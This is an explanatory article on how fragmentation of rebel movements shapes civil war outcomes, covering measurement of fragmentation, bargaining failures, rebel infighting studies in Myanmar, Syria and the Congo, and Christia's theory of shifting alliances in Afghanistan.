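# Fragmentation of rebel movements and its effect on civil war outcomes

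## What counts as a fragmented rebel movement?

A civil war is an armed conflict within a state between its government and one or more organised groups that want to replace that government, change it or take territory out of its control. The rebel side often includes several groups. They may claim to speak for the same people, fight the same army and want roughly the same thing, but each has its own leaders, fighters and money, and they sometimes fight each other. Political scientists call such a movement fragmented. Over the past two decades, they have studied whether fragmented movements fight among themselves more than cohesive ones do, get less from the state, or lose more often. The answers depend a good deal on what each researcher counts as fragmentation.

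### Wars, movements and dyads

Many of the numbers come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. UCDP records an armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, fight over government or territory and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. It classes a conflict that kills at least 1,000 in a year as a war and one that kills fewer as minor. These totals include civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment, but UCDP counts deliberate killings of civilians separately. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) reports 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025 by this definition, the highest number since 1946. Some researchers use the term "civil war" for conflicts with at least 25 deaths and others only for those with at least 1,000, so two studies of "civil wars" may not cover the same cases.

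A movement is the set of all organisations that claim to act for the same population or cause against a state, such as those that claim to speak for the Tamils of Sri Lanka. *A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour 2012) counts a body as an organisation if it has its own leadership and structure, recognises no higher command and makes demands about the population's collective aims. Organisations in the same movement can make conflicting demands. They do not have to be armed, so parties, trade unions and civic associations can qualify too.

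A dyad is a pair of opponents, usually the government and one rebel organisation. A government that faces three rebel groups over the same issue is in one conflict with three dyads. The *UCDP Dyadic Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) applies the 25-death threshold to each dyad separately. If two rebel groups each fight the government and 20 people die in each of those fights, the dataset shows no conflict that year. If one group had done all the fighting, the same 40 deaths would have put the conflict in the dataset. When a group splits, the larger part keeps the old identity, and the splinter enters the data only once its own fighting with the government passes the threshold. So a count of rebel groups based on these data probably misses the smallest ones, and misses more of them in low-level conflicts than in bloody ones. UCDP puts fighting between two rebel groups in a separate category,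 "non-state conflict", so a researcher who looks only at government–rebel dyads will miss it.

### The dual contest

An organisation in a divided movement fights the state for something that would benefit everyone it claims to represent, and it competes with its rivals for things they cannot all have, such as leadership, recruits, money and posts in a future government. Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012), in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*, call these dual contests. Corsica, one of the cases that Bakke and colleagues discuss, illustrates the difference. If France grants the island more autonomy, every Corsican lives under the new arrangement, including the supporters of organisations that did nothing to win it, but the organisations must still compete over who runs the autonomous government.

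Organisations have reason to cooperate because they share an aim, but they also compete for private rewards. An organisation may care more about delivering the victory itself than about whether the movement wins. Organisations also disagree sincerely about whether to settle for autonomy or hold out for independence, and about whether to use violence at all. Their motives are hard to judge from outside because an organisation can use such a disagreement as cover for trying to take over the leadership.

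### Three dimensions

Earlier studies variously measured fragmentation by counting organisations, recording splits, or looking at the institutions that tie organisations together. Bakke and colleagues proposed treating it as a matter of degree along three dimensions: the number of organisations, the strength of the institutions that join them, and the distribution of power among them. A movement can be cohesive on one dimension and badly divided on another.

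The number of organizations in a rebel movement is an obvious measure of its fragmentation. Fronts and coordinating committees do not count as organizations if their members keep their own commands, because they belong under a separate measure, the institutions that link the organizations.

Institutions vary in breadth (how many of the important organisations they include) and in depth (how far they can constrain them), and a strongly institutionalised movement needs both. The Palestine Liberation Organization included many Palestinian factions, but Hamas stayed outside it. An institution can also become so deep that its members merge into it. An alliance becomes a merger when an organisation accepts the institution's command, after which it no longer counts as a separate organisation. When fighting broke out over Nagorno-Karabakh in 1988, the Armenian side had as many as fifty paramilitary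 groups. In late 1992 a State Defense Committee began to absorb them into a regular army, and by the ceasefire of 1994 the Armenians had won. Azerbaijan's governments never gained control of their own militias.

Power is the hardest of the three to measure. A movement of ten equally strong organisations is very different from one with a single dominant organisation and nine minor ones, though both contain ten. Large statistical studies tend to use troop numbers, but strength also comes from money, votes, legitimacy and foreign backing, and which of these matters most depends on whether there is a war.

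Bakke and colleagues deliberately left infighting, defection and the wrecking of peace deals off this list so that researchers could ask whether fragmentation causes them. A movement can be deeply divided without its factions fighting each other. If infighting were part of the definition, the finding that fragmented movements fight among themselves would be true by definition.

Their example of Kosovo shows how much the distribution of power within a movement can change in about a decade while its organisations share the same goal, in this case ending Serbian rule. In the early 1990s most Kosovo Albanians followed the Democratic League of Kosovo (LDK), a pacifist party that resisted Serbian rule. It won unofficial elections in 1992 by a landslide, organised a boycott of state institutions and built a parallel state. Its more militant rivals were weak. In 1997 a small number of militants around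 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) launched an insurgency. After a short period of rough parity, popular support swung to the KLA within a year, both in Kosovo and in the diaspora. Arms depots in neighbouring Albania and NATO's intervention in 1999 strengthened it further. After the war, the UN administration insisted on multi-party politics, the KLA broke up into parties under its former commanders, and power was again dispersed among several rivals.

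In Kosovo, a researcher who measured power only by the number of fighters would have given the LDK a score of zero for the years when it led the movement. A dataset built on battle deaths would leave those years out because they came before the insurgency. *Civil war as a social process* argues against such cut-offs in general, and treats the mobilisation before large-scale violence and the politics after it as part of a civil war.

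### Three ways to put a number on it

Statistical work usually needs one number per movement per year. Take an invented movement of four organisations, with 9,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 500 fighters.

Counting the organisations gives 4. This is the easiest measure and a common one. *From Claims to Violence*, a study of ethnic conflict, uses the logarithm of the count, so that an increase from one organisation to two is treated the same as an increase from ten to twenty. Both versions give the group with 500 fighters the same weight as the group with 9,000.

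Krause, in *The Structure of Success* (2014), counts only "significant" groups, meaning the strongest group and any other that is at least a third as strong in members, wealth or seats in shared institutions. If a movement's groups have 9,000, 4,000 and 2,000 fighters, the threshold is 3,000 and two groups count. This threshold is lower than the 50 to 80 per cent of the leader's strength that scholars generally require when they count great powers, because armed groups grow and shrink fast, and one with a third of the leader's recruits can realistically overtake it. Krause calls a movement with one significant group hegemonic, and finds that such movements succeed more often. A movement with two or more is "united" if they all belong to one alliance and "fragmented" if they do not. This use of "fragmented" is narrower than that of Bakke and colleagues, on whose scale a movement that Krause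 calls united would still be fragmented to some degree.

The effective number comes from the study of party systems, where Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced it in 1979. The recipe is to work out each organisation's share of all the fighters, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here the shares are about 0.58, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.03. Their squares add up to about 0.42, and 1 divided by 0.42 is about 2.4. Four equal organisations would score 4, and a movement in which one organisation has nearly all the fighters would score a little over 1. The sum of the squares is the chance that two fighters drawn at random belong to the same organisation, in this case 42 per cent.

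Now let the largest organisation absorb the second largest.

| Measure | 9,000 / 4,000 / 2,000 / 500 | 13,000 / 2,000 / 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 4 | 3 |
| Significant groups (Krause) | 2 | 1 |
| Effective number | about 2.4 | about 1.4 |

The merger lowers the plain count by one, as it would have fallen if the smallest group had disbanded. The other two measures distinguish the two cases. If the 500 fighters had disbanded, there would still be two significant groups and the effective number would be about 2.2. After the merger, the leading group has no serious rival, so both measures are lower.

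Krause's count has its own weakness, a sharp cutoff at one third. After the merger, the movement would be hegemonic if a rival had 4,300 fighters but not if it had 4,400, though a difference of a hundred recruits is unlikely to matter much. The effective number has no such cutoff, but it needs decent figures for every organisation's size, and for rebel groups these are often guesses. Bakke and colleagues warn that collecting data on all three of their dimensions takes a great deal of labour even for a single movement, which probably explains why plain counts are so popular. None of the three numbers measures institutions. If the four organisations set up a joint council but kept their own commands, every figure in the first column would stay the same.

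### How common divided movements are

Rebel movements are commonly divided. Using UCDP data, Walter (2019) finds in *Explaining the number of rebel groups in civil wars* that only half of all civil wars from 1946 to 2015 had a single rebel group. Bakke and colleagues report that most movements for self-determination (autonomy or independence for a people within a state) active since the 1960s contained more than one organisation, and often many more. They also cite a study that found splintering in almost half of all civil wars since 1989. Longoni (2021), in *How civil conflicts end*, writes that rebel groups have proliferated over the past three decades and that this is one reason civil conflicts have become harder to resolve.

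These figures measure different things. Walter counted rebel groups per war, and two groups in one war may belong to different movements. One of her most consistent findings was that the number of ethnic or religious groups in a country helps to explain how many rebel groups a war has, which suggests that in some of these wars the government fought several peoples, each with its own rebel group. The self-determination figures are by movement, but they include unarmed organisations. *Introducing the Strategies of Resistance Data Project* describes a dataset of 1,124 organisations in such movements between 1960 and 2005, covering conventional politics and nonviolent tactics as well as violence. "Half of civil wars" and "most self-determination movements" are both fair summaries, but neither gives the share of armed movements that consist of rival armed organisations.

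Fragmentation also changes during a conflict, as it did in Kosovo and Eritrea. Eritrea's badly split movement became cohesive between the 1970s and the 1980s. In *E pluribus unum, ex uno plures*, Seymour, Bakke and Cunningham (2016) found that competition between the state and the movement, and among the factions, was a central cause of fragmentation. Repression, concessions to the movement's demands and the turn to violence all played a part. This makes the effects of fragmentation harder to measure. If a state's concessions help to divide a movement, then a correlation between division and concessions could mean that either one caused the other.

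### Why deals fail, and how to read a hazard ratio

Many theories of fragmentation's effects are based on the idea that war is a failure of bargaining. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so some deal should normally leave each better off than war would. Two obstacles can prevent such a deal.

One obstacle to a settlement is the information problem, in which each side is unsure of the other's strength, aims or resolve. Suppose a government and a rebel group dispute a province worth 100 to either of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The rebels put their chance of winning at 60 per cent, so fighting is worth 50 to them (60 minus 10) and they refuse anything less. The government puts the rebels' chance at only 30 per cent, so it expects to come out of a war with 60 (70 minus 10) and will give up 40 at most, which leaves no deal that satisfies both. If they agreed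 that the rebels' chance was 45 per cent, both would accept any deal that gave the rebels between 35 and 55. But neither side can resolve the disagreement by telling the other its true strength, because each has a reason to bluff and the other knows it. A government facing a divided movement has to guess at the strength and aims of several groups at once.

The other is the commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. Suppose the same two sides now agree on the odds and on a deal that gives the rebels 45 if they disarm first. Without their weapons, the rebels' chance of winning a new war falls to 10 per cent, and a new war is worth nothing to them (10 minus 10). They would then have no reason to resist if the government took back the whole province. The rebels foresee this, so they keep their guns and the war goes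 on, although both sides liked the terms.

In a divided movement, a leader who signs a deal cannot bind organisations outside his command. A post on the Oxford University Politics Blog uses the term "veto players" for actors that can block a comprehensive settlement and continue the war on their own, and reports that wars with more of them last substantially longer. Not every organisation is a veto player. Terrain, money and foreign help would matter as much as size in determining whether the group with 500 fighters in the invented movement could keep a war going alone.

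Researchers often report findings about timing as hazard ratios. The hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet, and the hazard ratio compares that chance between two groups. Suppose that 10 per cent of the united movements still at war reach a settlement each year. If divided movements have a hazard ratio of 0.5 relative to united ones, about 5 per cent of those still at war settle each year. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio of 2 would mean that divided movements settled at twice the rate of united ones.

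A ratio of 0.5 means that divided movements settle at half the rate of united ones, not that half as many ever settle. After ten years, about 65 per cent of the united movements in this example would have settled, against about 40 per cent of the divided ones, and at these rates nearly all movements of both kinds would eventually settle if the wars lasted long enough. A ratio of 2 is good if the event being measured is a settlement but bad if it is infighting. If the margin of error around a ratio includes 1, as a range of 0.7 to 1.6 does, the data are compatible with no difference.

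## Why do rebels with a common enemy fight each other?

Infighting is common among rebel groups, even though the fighters they lose can no longer fight the army and the government benefits whoever wins. Fjelde and Nilsson (2012), in *Rebels against Rebels*, tracked 88 rebel groups between 1989 and 2007, in 37 conflicts that each had at least two such groups. At some point, 25 of the 88 fought another rebel group in clashes that killed at least 25 people in a year. This count excludes smaller clashes, so the real share is probably higher.

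Rebels may fight each other over recruits, money and territory, or over who represents the movement in talks. They may also fight because they fear a rival's growing strength or want different things from the war. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same fight.

### Recruits, money and territory

A rebel group has to pay, feed and replace its fighters, and a rival can take some sources of support more easily than others. A rival can seize a poppy field by force, but not the ethnic loyalty or political credentials that a group has built over years. Fjelde and Nilsson therefore expected groups that live off resources that can be seized to fight other rebels more. In the Shan region of Myanmar, the Mong Tai Army and the United Wa State Army fought over opium fields and drug routes, and between 200 and 700 rebels died in the first half of 1990 alone.

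Rebel groups also fight each other over territory. Where the army cannot reach, a group can offer civilians protection in return for recruits, food, shelter and information. A second group that offers the same protection leaves the first with less of each. With the army absent, the first group also risks less by attacking the newcomer. In Nagaland, in north-east India, the dominant faction of the Naga rebels taxed goods moving through the Dimapur area and used force against two other factions that challenged its control.

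*Either with us or against us* (2026) documents selective violence against demobilised rebels when rebel groups fragment. One plausible reason is that trained fighters are valuable recruits, and a group may want to keep them from joining a rival.

To test their argument, Fjelde and Nilsson recorded whether each group fought another rebel group in each year. This happened in 67 of 752 group-years, or about 9 per cent. They then estimated the annual risk of such fighting under each condition for a group that was typical in every other respect. The baseline risk for such a group was well under 1 per cent.

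| Condition | Annual risk without it | Annual risk with it | Margin of error for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug cultivation in the conflict zone | 0.58% | 3.29% | 0.3 to 10.6 |
| Control of territory beyond the government's reach | 0.55% | 1.36% | 0.1 to 2.8 |
| About two-thirds or more of all rebel troops | 0.52% | 1.90% | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| About one-third or less of all rebel troops | 0.55% | 3.11% | 0.9 to 5.4 |
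| Weak state | 0.57% | 2.36% | 0.4 to 5.6 |

The results on territory and drugs fit the argument, although the estimate for drugs has a very wide margin of error. The gemstone result does not fit, because gemstones are as easy to loot as drugs, yet groups in gem-producing conflict zones, if anything, fought other rebels less. Fjelde and Nilsson suggest that groups busy with mining may have less time to fight, or may even cooperate. The effect of oil was positive but uncertain. The resource data also describe the whole conflict zone, so they cannot show that the groups that fought were the ones with access to the drugs. Overall, the results are decent evidence that drugs in a conflict zone lead to rebel infighting, but weaker evidence that lootable resources in general do.

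### Who speaks for the movement

A government that negotiates with a divided movement usually wants to buy off as few groups as it can. Any group may be left out, so each has a reason to get rid of rivals before the talks. Fjelde and Nilsson argue that this pressure is greatest for the strongest and weakest groups. A strong group has to share the gains with small groups that win more in negotiations than their troop numbers would suggest. A weak group has little to lose and a lot to gain from recognition, and is also an easy target. In Burundi in 1997, the strong Palipehutu-FNL fought the CNDD, a group in military decline, reportedly because the CNDD had decided to open talks with the government.

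The government's strength also affects whether rebels fight each other. While the government can grant concessions, rebels focus on it. Once it collapses, each group's future depends mainly on its position relative to the others. Fjelde and Nilsson treated a state as weak if its political institutions mixed democratic and autocratic features. This is a crude measure, but they got very similar results when they used low income per head instead.

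They count a group as weak if it has a third or less of all the rebel troops in the conflict. If four groups are equal in size, each has a quarter of the troops, so all four count as weak although none is weaker than the others. The category therefore partly measures how many groups there are, and some of the extra risk in the table may come from having more groups in the conflict.

Fjelde and Nilsson estimate that the odds of fighting other rebels were about four times as high for groups with support from a foreign state and about three times as high for groups that mobilised along ethnic lines. They think ethnic groups are more exposed to such fighting because they cannot easily look for supporters elsewhere. But their data do not record whether the two sides in a fight came from the same ethnic group, or which side started it.

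### Fear of a rival's growth

The commitment problem arises among rebels as well as between rebels and the state, because nobody can enforce a deal between them. Suppose two equally strong groups dispute the leadership of their movement, which is worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting is worth 40 to each group (half of 100, minus 10), so both would do better to share the leadership equally. But one group expects a large arms shipment, after which it would win a fight 80 per cent of the time. Fighting would then be worth 70 to it, so it would accept no split that left its rival more than 30. The rival can get 40 by attacking now and no more than 30 by waiting, so it attacks. The group expecting the weapons could promise to stick to the equal split, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once they arrived.

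Rebel groups may also fight if a surprise attack would give either side a big advantage, because each then has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer peace. Uncertainty adds to the risk of fighting. *Bargaining Between Rebel Groups and the Outside Option of Violence* models two groups that trade offers over goods such as supply routes, natural resources and control of civilians. Neither is fully informed about the other, and either can break off the talks and fight.

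Costantino Pischedda has built the fullest theory along these lines, in the article *Wars Within Wars* (2018) and the book *Conflict Among Rebels* (2020). He focuses on groups that draw on the same ethnic population. Because supporters can move between these groups, they are especially dangerous to each other, and the winner of a fight can hope to take over the loser's recruits and base. He expects them to fight in two situations. In a window of opportunity, a group is strong enough to destroy a co-ethnic rival without heavy losses and does not expect the government to take advantage of the fighting. In a window of vulnerability, a group is losing ground fast to a co-ethnic rival and gambles on an attack while it still has some chance, like the group in the example above.

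Pischedda traces this logic in Iraqi Kurdistan and Ethiopia's Tigray region, among other cases. The Tigray People's Liberation Front, founded in 1975, eliminated the smaller Tigray Liberation Front that same year. The two main Iraqi Kurdish parties, the Kurdistan Democratic Party and the younger Patriotic Union of Kurdistan, fought each other at intervals from the late 1970s, although both opposed Baghdad.

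The situations in Fjelde and Nilsson's results on territory and weak states look much like windows of opportunity, since in both the government is poorly placed to exploit a fight among its enemies. The window theory is harder to test, because someone who already knows that a war broke out can usually find an earlier shift in power. Supporting the theory requires evidence that co-ethnic groups mostly don't fight each other when there is no such window. That evidence depends on good yearly estimates of the groups' strength, which are rare.

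### Which divided movements fight most

The mechanisms so far concern individual groups. Bakke and colleagues used their three dimensions of fragmentation to predict which kinds of movements would have the most infighting.

| Type of movement | Chance of infighting | Expected form |
|---|---|---|
| Many organisations, weak institutions, dispersed power | Very high | Widespread but small and indecisive clashes |
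| Few organisations, weak institutions, dispersed power | Lower | Draws in all the organisations and their supporters |
| Many organisations, strong institutions, dispersed power | Lower | Starts with newcomers or with members that break away |
| Many organisations, weak institutions, one dominant organisation | Lower | Local but decisive attacks by or on the dominant organisation |

Infighting is more likely when there are more rebel organisations, partly because there are more pairs that could fall out. Three organisations form three pairs, and six form fifteen. If each pair had an independent 5 per cent chance of fighting in a year, the chance of at least one fight would be about 14 per cent with three organisations and 54 per cent with six. Institutions help prevent fighting by giving rivals somewhere to settle disputes and a way to enforce the result. A dominant organisation can deter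 challengers or absorb them.

Bakke and colleagues illustrate the predictions with three movements but do not claim that these cases test them. The rebellion in Darfur began in 2003 with two main organisations, whose leaders contained the clashes between them. After both organisations splintered in 2005 and 2006, partly over a peace settlement, small and indecisive fights spread across the region. The Chechen nationalists had no serious infighting in 1990 and 1991, when a national congress coordinated them. In 1993 their leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, dissolved the parliament, and his supporters and opponents were soon fighting each other.

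Among the Tamils of Sri Lanka, weak armed groups fought local skirmishes until the mid-1980s. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam then set out to destroy the others, including former allies, and dominated the movement by the end of the decade. Infighting declined after that, as predicted. But the Tigers had become dominant by killing their rivals, so their dominance was not a peaceful alternative to infighting. Infighting rose again when one of the Tigers' commanders broke away.

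Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the number of factions matters, using data on self-determination groups from 1960 to 2008. They found that more factions meant more fighting between factions, more violence against the state and more attacks on civilians of the factions' own ethnic group. Factions were also more likely to use violence when more of the others did, and the arrival of a new faction prompted violence from the existing ones. This last result is hard to explain by the number of factions alone and suggests that established factions defend their position.

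Fjelde and Nilsson, by contrast, found no significant effect when they added the number of groups to their analysis. They point to the difference in samples. Cunningham and colleagues used a random sample of 21 separatist conflicts and counted nonviolent organisations as well, while Fjelde and Nilsson covered rebel groups in all kinds of civil conflict. Their own design probably matters too, because they left out conflicts with a single rebel group and their category of weak groups already captures some of the effect of crowding. The 25-death threshold would also miss many of the small clashes that Bakke and colleagues expect in the most fragmented movements. The null result is a reason to doubt that the number of groups matters in all civil conflicts, but it does not overturn the finding for self-determination movements.

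The evidence for the prediction about dominance is weaker. Fjelde and Nilsson found that very strong groups and their weak rivals both fight more than evenly matched groups, whereas they should fight less if a dominant organisation kept the peace. The death threshold may also explain part of this, because it captures a decisive campaign like that of the Tigers but misses years of skirmishing among equals.

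### Ideology and the Syrian rebels

Rebels who share an enemy may still want very different countries after the war. Gade, Hafez and Gabbay (2019), in *Fratricide in rebel movements*, asked whether such differences explain who fought whom in Syria. They used the rebels' own statements and posts to record 508 episodes of infighting between 2013 and 2015. Some episodes involved several groups, so the data contain 697 clashes between pairs of groups. Of the 44 groups they followed, 30 fought at least one other, and these ranged from about 500 to 40,000 members.

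Researchers scored each group from 1 to 5 on three questions: how far it framed the war as Sunnis against Shiites, how closely it followed Salafism (a puritanical strain of Sunni Islam), and how far it wanted to change Syria's borders. On average, secular nationalists and Kurdish separatists scored low and jihadists such as the Islamic State (ISIL) scored high.

They then correlated the scores of the two groups in each clash and got −0.62. A correlation of 1 would mean that groups fought only those with the same ideology, and a strongly negative one would mean that they mostly fought their ideological opposites. For comparison, they simulated networks in which each group fought about as often as it really did but ideology played no part in the choice of opponent. The simulated correlations averaged −0.28, and almost none of the 10,000 came close to the real figure. The simulated average is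 itself negative, probably because ISIL was at one extreme of the scale and fought so often that many of its opponents had to be unlike it.

Groups of unequal size also fought each other more than the simulations predicted, with an observed correlation of −0.31 compared with −0.21 in the simulations. That pattern was clear in 2015 but absent in 2014. Sharing a foreign sponsor made no measurable difference.

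When Gade and colleagues put all the factors into one statistical model, ideological distance was still associated with infighting, even after they controlled for ISIL. Differences in group size may have a larger effect. Going from identical ideologies to the greatest possible distance raised their measure of infighting by about 0.14, while going from equal size to the greatest gap in size raised it by about 0.20. But the effect of size lost statistical significance when they used the raw number of clashes, or simply whether two groups had fought, so ideology is the more reliable finding.

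Ideology and Pischedda's windows mostly explain different things. Ideological distance helps to predict which groups will fight, while Pischedda's theory is also meant to predict when. Of the 697 clashes, 260 took place in 2014 and 424 in 2015, leaving very few in 2013. The groups' ideologies probably did not change enough in two years to explain this increase. The balance of power did change, as ISIL broke away from the Al-Nusrah Front in 2013 and expanded rapidly. Gade and colleagues give each group a single size for the whole period, so their analysis cannot detect a window opening or closing.

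Shared ethnicity also explains little of the pattern within Syria. Apart from the Kurdish forces, most of the main groups recruited among Sunni Arabs, so most pairs shared an ethnicity whether they fought or not. Unequal groups fought more, which is at least compatible with a window of opportunity. Both bodies of evidence fit a reading in which shifts in power create the chance or the need to attack, and ideology influences which rival a group picks. No study has yet tested power shifts and ideology together with yearly data on group strength.

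The Syrian data also give little support to the idea that rebels fight each other mainly over oil. Two eastern provinces had most of the country's oil and gas but only about 18 per cent of the infighting, compared with 38 per cent in Aleppo. The east may have had fewer groups to fight, and Aleppo had other things worth controlling.

In a companion study of cooperation among Syrian rebels, Gade and her co-authors found that groups with similar ideologies were more likely to work together. That agrees with the results on infighting, but ideologically similar groups do sometimes fight each other. In *Fratricidal Rebels*, a study of Algeria's civil war of 1992–2002, Hafez (2020) argues that extremist groups see challengers from their own ideological family as a particular threat, because these rivals can win over their members and marginalize them within the movement. Extremists are likely to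 respond by killing their rivals, while groups nearer the centre tend to form counter-alliances, compete in militancy or defect.

In the Syrian data, jihadist groups fought one another more often than nationalist and Kurdish groups did among themselves. Ideological distance generally raises the risk of infighting, and extremism seems to add a risk of its own, even between groups with similar ideologies. Neither risk has to be permanent. Civil War Paths' *Armed Group Constellations in Multiparty Civil Wars* describes how groups that had often fought each other as fiercely as they fought the regime went on to overthrow Assad in late 2024.

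### Rain and free-riding in the Congo

Most of the evidence above is correlational, and correlations are especially hard to interpret when groups react to one another. If two groups both fight more in the same year, either may have provoked the other, or an outside offensive may have drawn in both. *Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner, Thoenig and colleagues, 2017) separates these possibilities for the wars in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It covers about eighty armed actors between 1998 and 2010, including rebel groups, militias and foreign armies, and identifies which were allies and which were enemies.

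In their model, a group's effective strength depends on its own effort, plus a fraction of its allies' effort, minus a fraction of its enemies' effort:

effective strength = own effort + β × (allies' effort) − γ × (enemies' effort)

The groups compete for a prize, and each group's share depends on its effective strength relative to the others'. Each group aims for the level of strength beyond which a larger share would not justify more effort. It needs less effort of its own to reach that level when its allies do more, and more when its enemies do more.

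With made-up values of 0.2 for β and 0.1 for γ, and the total strength in the war held constant, a group cuts its effort by 20 if its allies raise theirs by 100. It raises its effort by 10 if its enemies raise theirs by 100.

To measure these reactions, König and colleagues needed something that changed one group's fighting without directly affecting the others, so they used rainfall. Good rains improve harvests, so local men have more to lose by leaving their farms to fight, and groups in the area tend to fight less. If a group fights more after good rains in an ally's territory, the likely cause is that the ally is fighting less.

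The method works only if rain in one area does not affect the fighting in another in any other way. Neighbouring areas often have similar weather, so the analysis also accounts for rain in the group's own area. Food prices are a harder problem, because a good harvest in one district can make food cheaper in the next.

The estimated effects were in the directions the model predicts. Groups fought more when their enemies fought more, and less when their allies fought more. The second reaction looks like free-riding, in which a group benefits from fighting that it leaves to others. If so, an alliance would produce less fighting than its members' combined forces suggest, because each member relies partly on the others.

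Some groups that fight less when an ally fights more may not be free-riding. If an ally's offensive makes a group safer, sending some fighters home is sensible, and a good division of labour would produce the same data. Many Congolese alliances were also informal and joined actors with different aims, so the estimates may not apply exactly to organisations that want the same thing from one state.

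What a government gains by weakening one group depends partly on how other groups react. The weakened group's allies have to fight harder to make up for the loss, while its enemies can fight less. If those enemies are rival rebels, they can move some of their fighters from the feud to other uses, perhaps including the war against the government.

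## Why did alliances keep shifting in Afghanistan and Bosnia?

Allies in a civil war often become enemies before it ends, and enemies become allies. This happened repeatedly in Afghanistan between 1992 and 1998 and in Bosnia between 1992 and 1995. In both countries Muslims fought Muslims, and groups that had recently been killing each other joined forces, though many people would expect a common religion or language to keep groups together. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), Fotini Christia attributes these shifts to power, drawing on fieldwork in both countries and interviews with people who had made the decisions. Later studies of rebel alliances tend to begin by challenging her book.

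### Winning, but not beside a stronger partner

Christia argues that a group wants to be on the winning side, which favours a large alliance, but also wants the largest possible share of the power that the winners will divide after the war, which favours a small one. The compromise is a minimum winning coalition, an alliance just strong enough to win.

The commitment problem makes it hard for these alliances to last. Allies may agree on how to divide power after victory, but nobody can stop the stronger partner from breaking the agreement and purging or subordinating the weaker one. A weak group may therefore prefer a longer war to a victory that leaves it alone with a stronger ally. Christia expects groups to keep changing sides unless one is powerful enough to win without help.

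In a hypothetical war, three groups, A, B and C, have strengths of 45, 30 and 25. The stronger side always wins, equal sides are equally likely to win, and the winners share gains worth 100 in proportion to their strength. No group can beat the other two together, so each needs an ally.

| Alliance | Combined strength | Shares of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75 | A 60, B 40 |
| A and C | 70 | A 64, C 36 |
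| B and C | 55 | B 55, C 45 |

B and C each do best by allying with the other, which leaves the strongest group alone. They are also nearly equal in strength, so neither could easily get rid of the other after the war.

Now suppose that B grows to 50 while A falls to 25, and C stays at 25. If B and C defeat A, C's share will be 33 instead of 45. If C joins A, the two of them will match B's strength, and C will get half of the gains if they win.

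The larger share alone does not justify the switch, because an even chance of 50 is worth 25, less than the 33 that C would get if B honours their bargain. But once A is gone, B will be twice as strong as C and could keep everything. If C sees only a 60 per cent chance that B will honour the bargain, staying is worth 20 and switching is worth 25. In this example, C should switch whenever it puts that chance below 75 per cent. A has good reason to welcome C, because otherwise it loses everything.

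The result changes if B has grown to 60 and the others have 20 each. A and C together would then be certain to lose, so C should stay with B and hope that B treats it well. Political scientists call this bandwagoning. Christia expects it only when one group looks likely to win outright. Otherwise, she expects groups to side with the weaker party.

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013) collected three reviews of the book and Christia's reply. One reviewer, Costantino Pischedda, who later developed the window theory of infighting, objected that a group which leaves a dominant alliance prolongs the war and risks ending up on the losing side, and that Christia's theory neglects both drawbacks. The example already includes the risk of losing. If the extra fighting also reduces C's payoff by 10, switching is worth only 15, and C should leave only if it thinks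 the chance that B will keep its word is below 45 per cent.

Christia answered that groups do consider the harm war does to them, but that their own destruction would be the worst harm, so they may do better to keep fighting. This is a reasonable defence of the switches, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an observer who doesn't know how much C distrusts B cannot say how strong B has to become before C should leave their alliance.

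### Why groups split

Christia sees a group as something like a small alliance of subgroups under local leaders. These subgroups existed before the war and usually differ by region or in their loyalty to rival leaders. Trust, a preference for one's own people and the ability to punish disloyalty bind them more tightly than allied groups are bound to each other. Victories strengthen these bonds by persuading local leaders that they are on the winning side, while defeats weaken them, especially when one subgroup suffers most of the losses. A dissatisfied subgroup can then join an opponent, fight on alone or take over the leadership of the whole group.

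Any of these alters the balance between groups, so a split in one group can make others change allies. Suppose B's 50 in the example consists of a northern wing of 30 and a southern wing of 20, and the southerners suffer most of the deaths in a lost battle. If they join A, the strengths are again 45, 30 and 25, ignoring casualties. C, which had just left B, now has a reason to rejoin B.

In this theory, shared identity therefore matters a good deal within groups but very little between them. Leaders choose allies for their strength, then tell their followers a story about what the groups have in common. When the balance of power shifts, they replace that story with another. Paul Staniland, another of the reviewers, asked why, if leaders seek power, a common identity should hold a group together but not an alliance. He suspected that the most interesting bargaining takes place while a group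 is forming, before Christia's analysis begins. Christia replied that every theory has to take something as given, and that she had not set out to explain where groups come from.

### Afghanistan, 1992–1998

Afghanistan's Communist government fell in April 1992, three years after the last Soviet troops left. Four forces dominated the struggle that followed. Ahmad Shah Massoud commanded the mainly Tajik fighters of Jamiat-e Islami, whose leader, Burhanuddin Rabbani, became president that summer. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar led the mainly Pashtun Hezb-e Islami. Abdul Rashid Dostum led mainly Uzbek troops who had fought for the Communists until the last months of the regime. Abdul Ali Mazari led Hezb-e Wahdat, the main party of the Hazaras, a mostly Shia minority.

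| Date | Change of sides |
|---|---|
| April 1992 | Massoud and Dostum, with Wahdat on their side, drive Hekmatyar's men out of Kabul |
| Winter of 1992–93 | Wahdat leaves Massoud for Hekmatyar |
| January 1994 | Dostum leaves Massoud and attacks Kabul together with Hekmatyar |
| March 1995 | Massoud attacks Wahdat in Kabul; Mazari turns to the Taliban and dies in their custody |
| June 1996 | Hekmatyar joins Rabbani's government as prime minister |
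| October 1996 | Massoud, Dostum and Wahdat ally against the Taliban, who have just taken Kabul |
| May 1997 | Dostum's subordinate Malik lets the Taliban into the north, then turns on them |

The moves by Wahdat and Dostum shifted strength from the side that held the capital to the side trying to capture it, as the theory predicts. They also crossed ethnic lines. Christia describes Pashtuns and Hazaras as sworn enemies, and says a better grasp of alliance behaviour would have explained their coalition.

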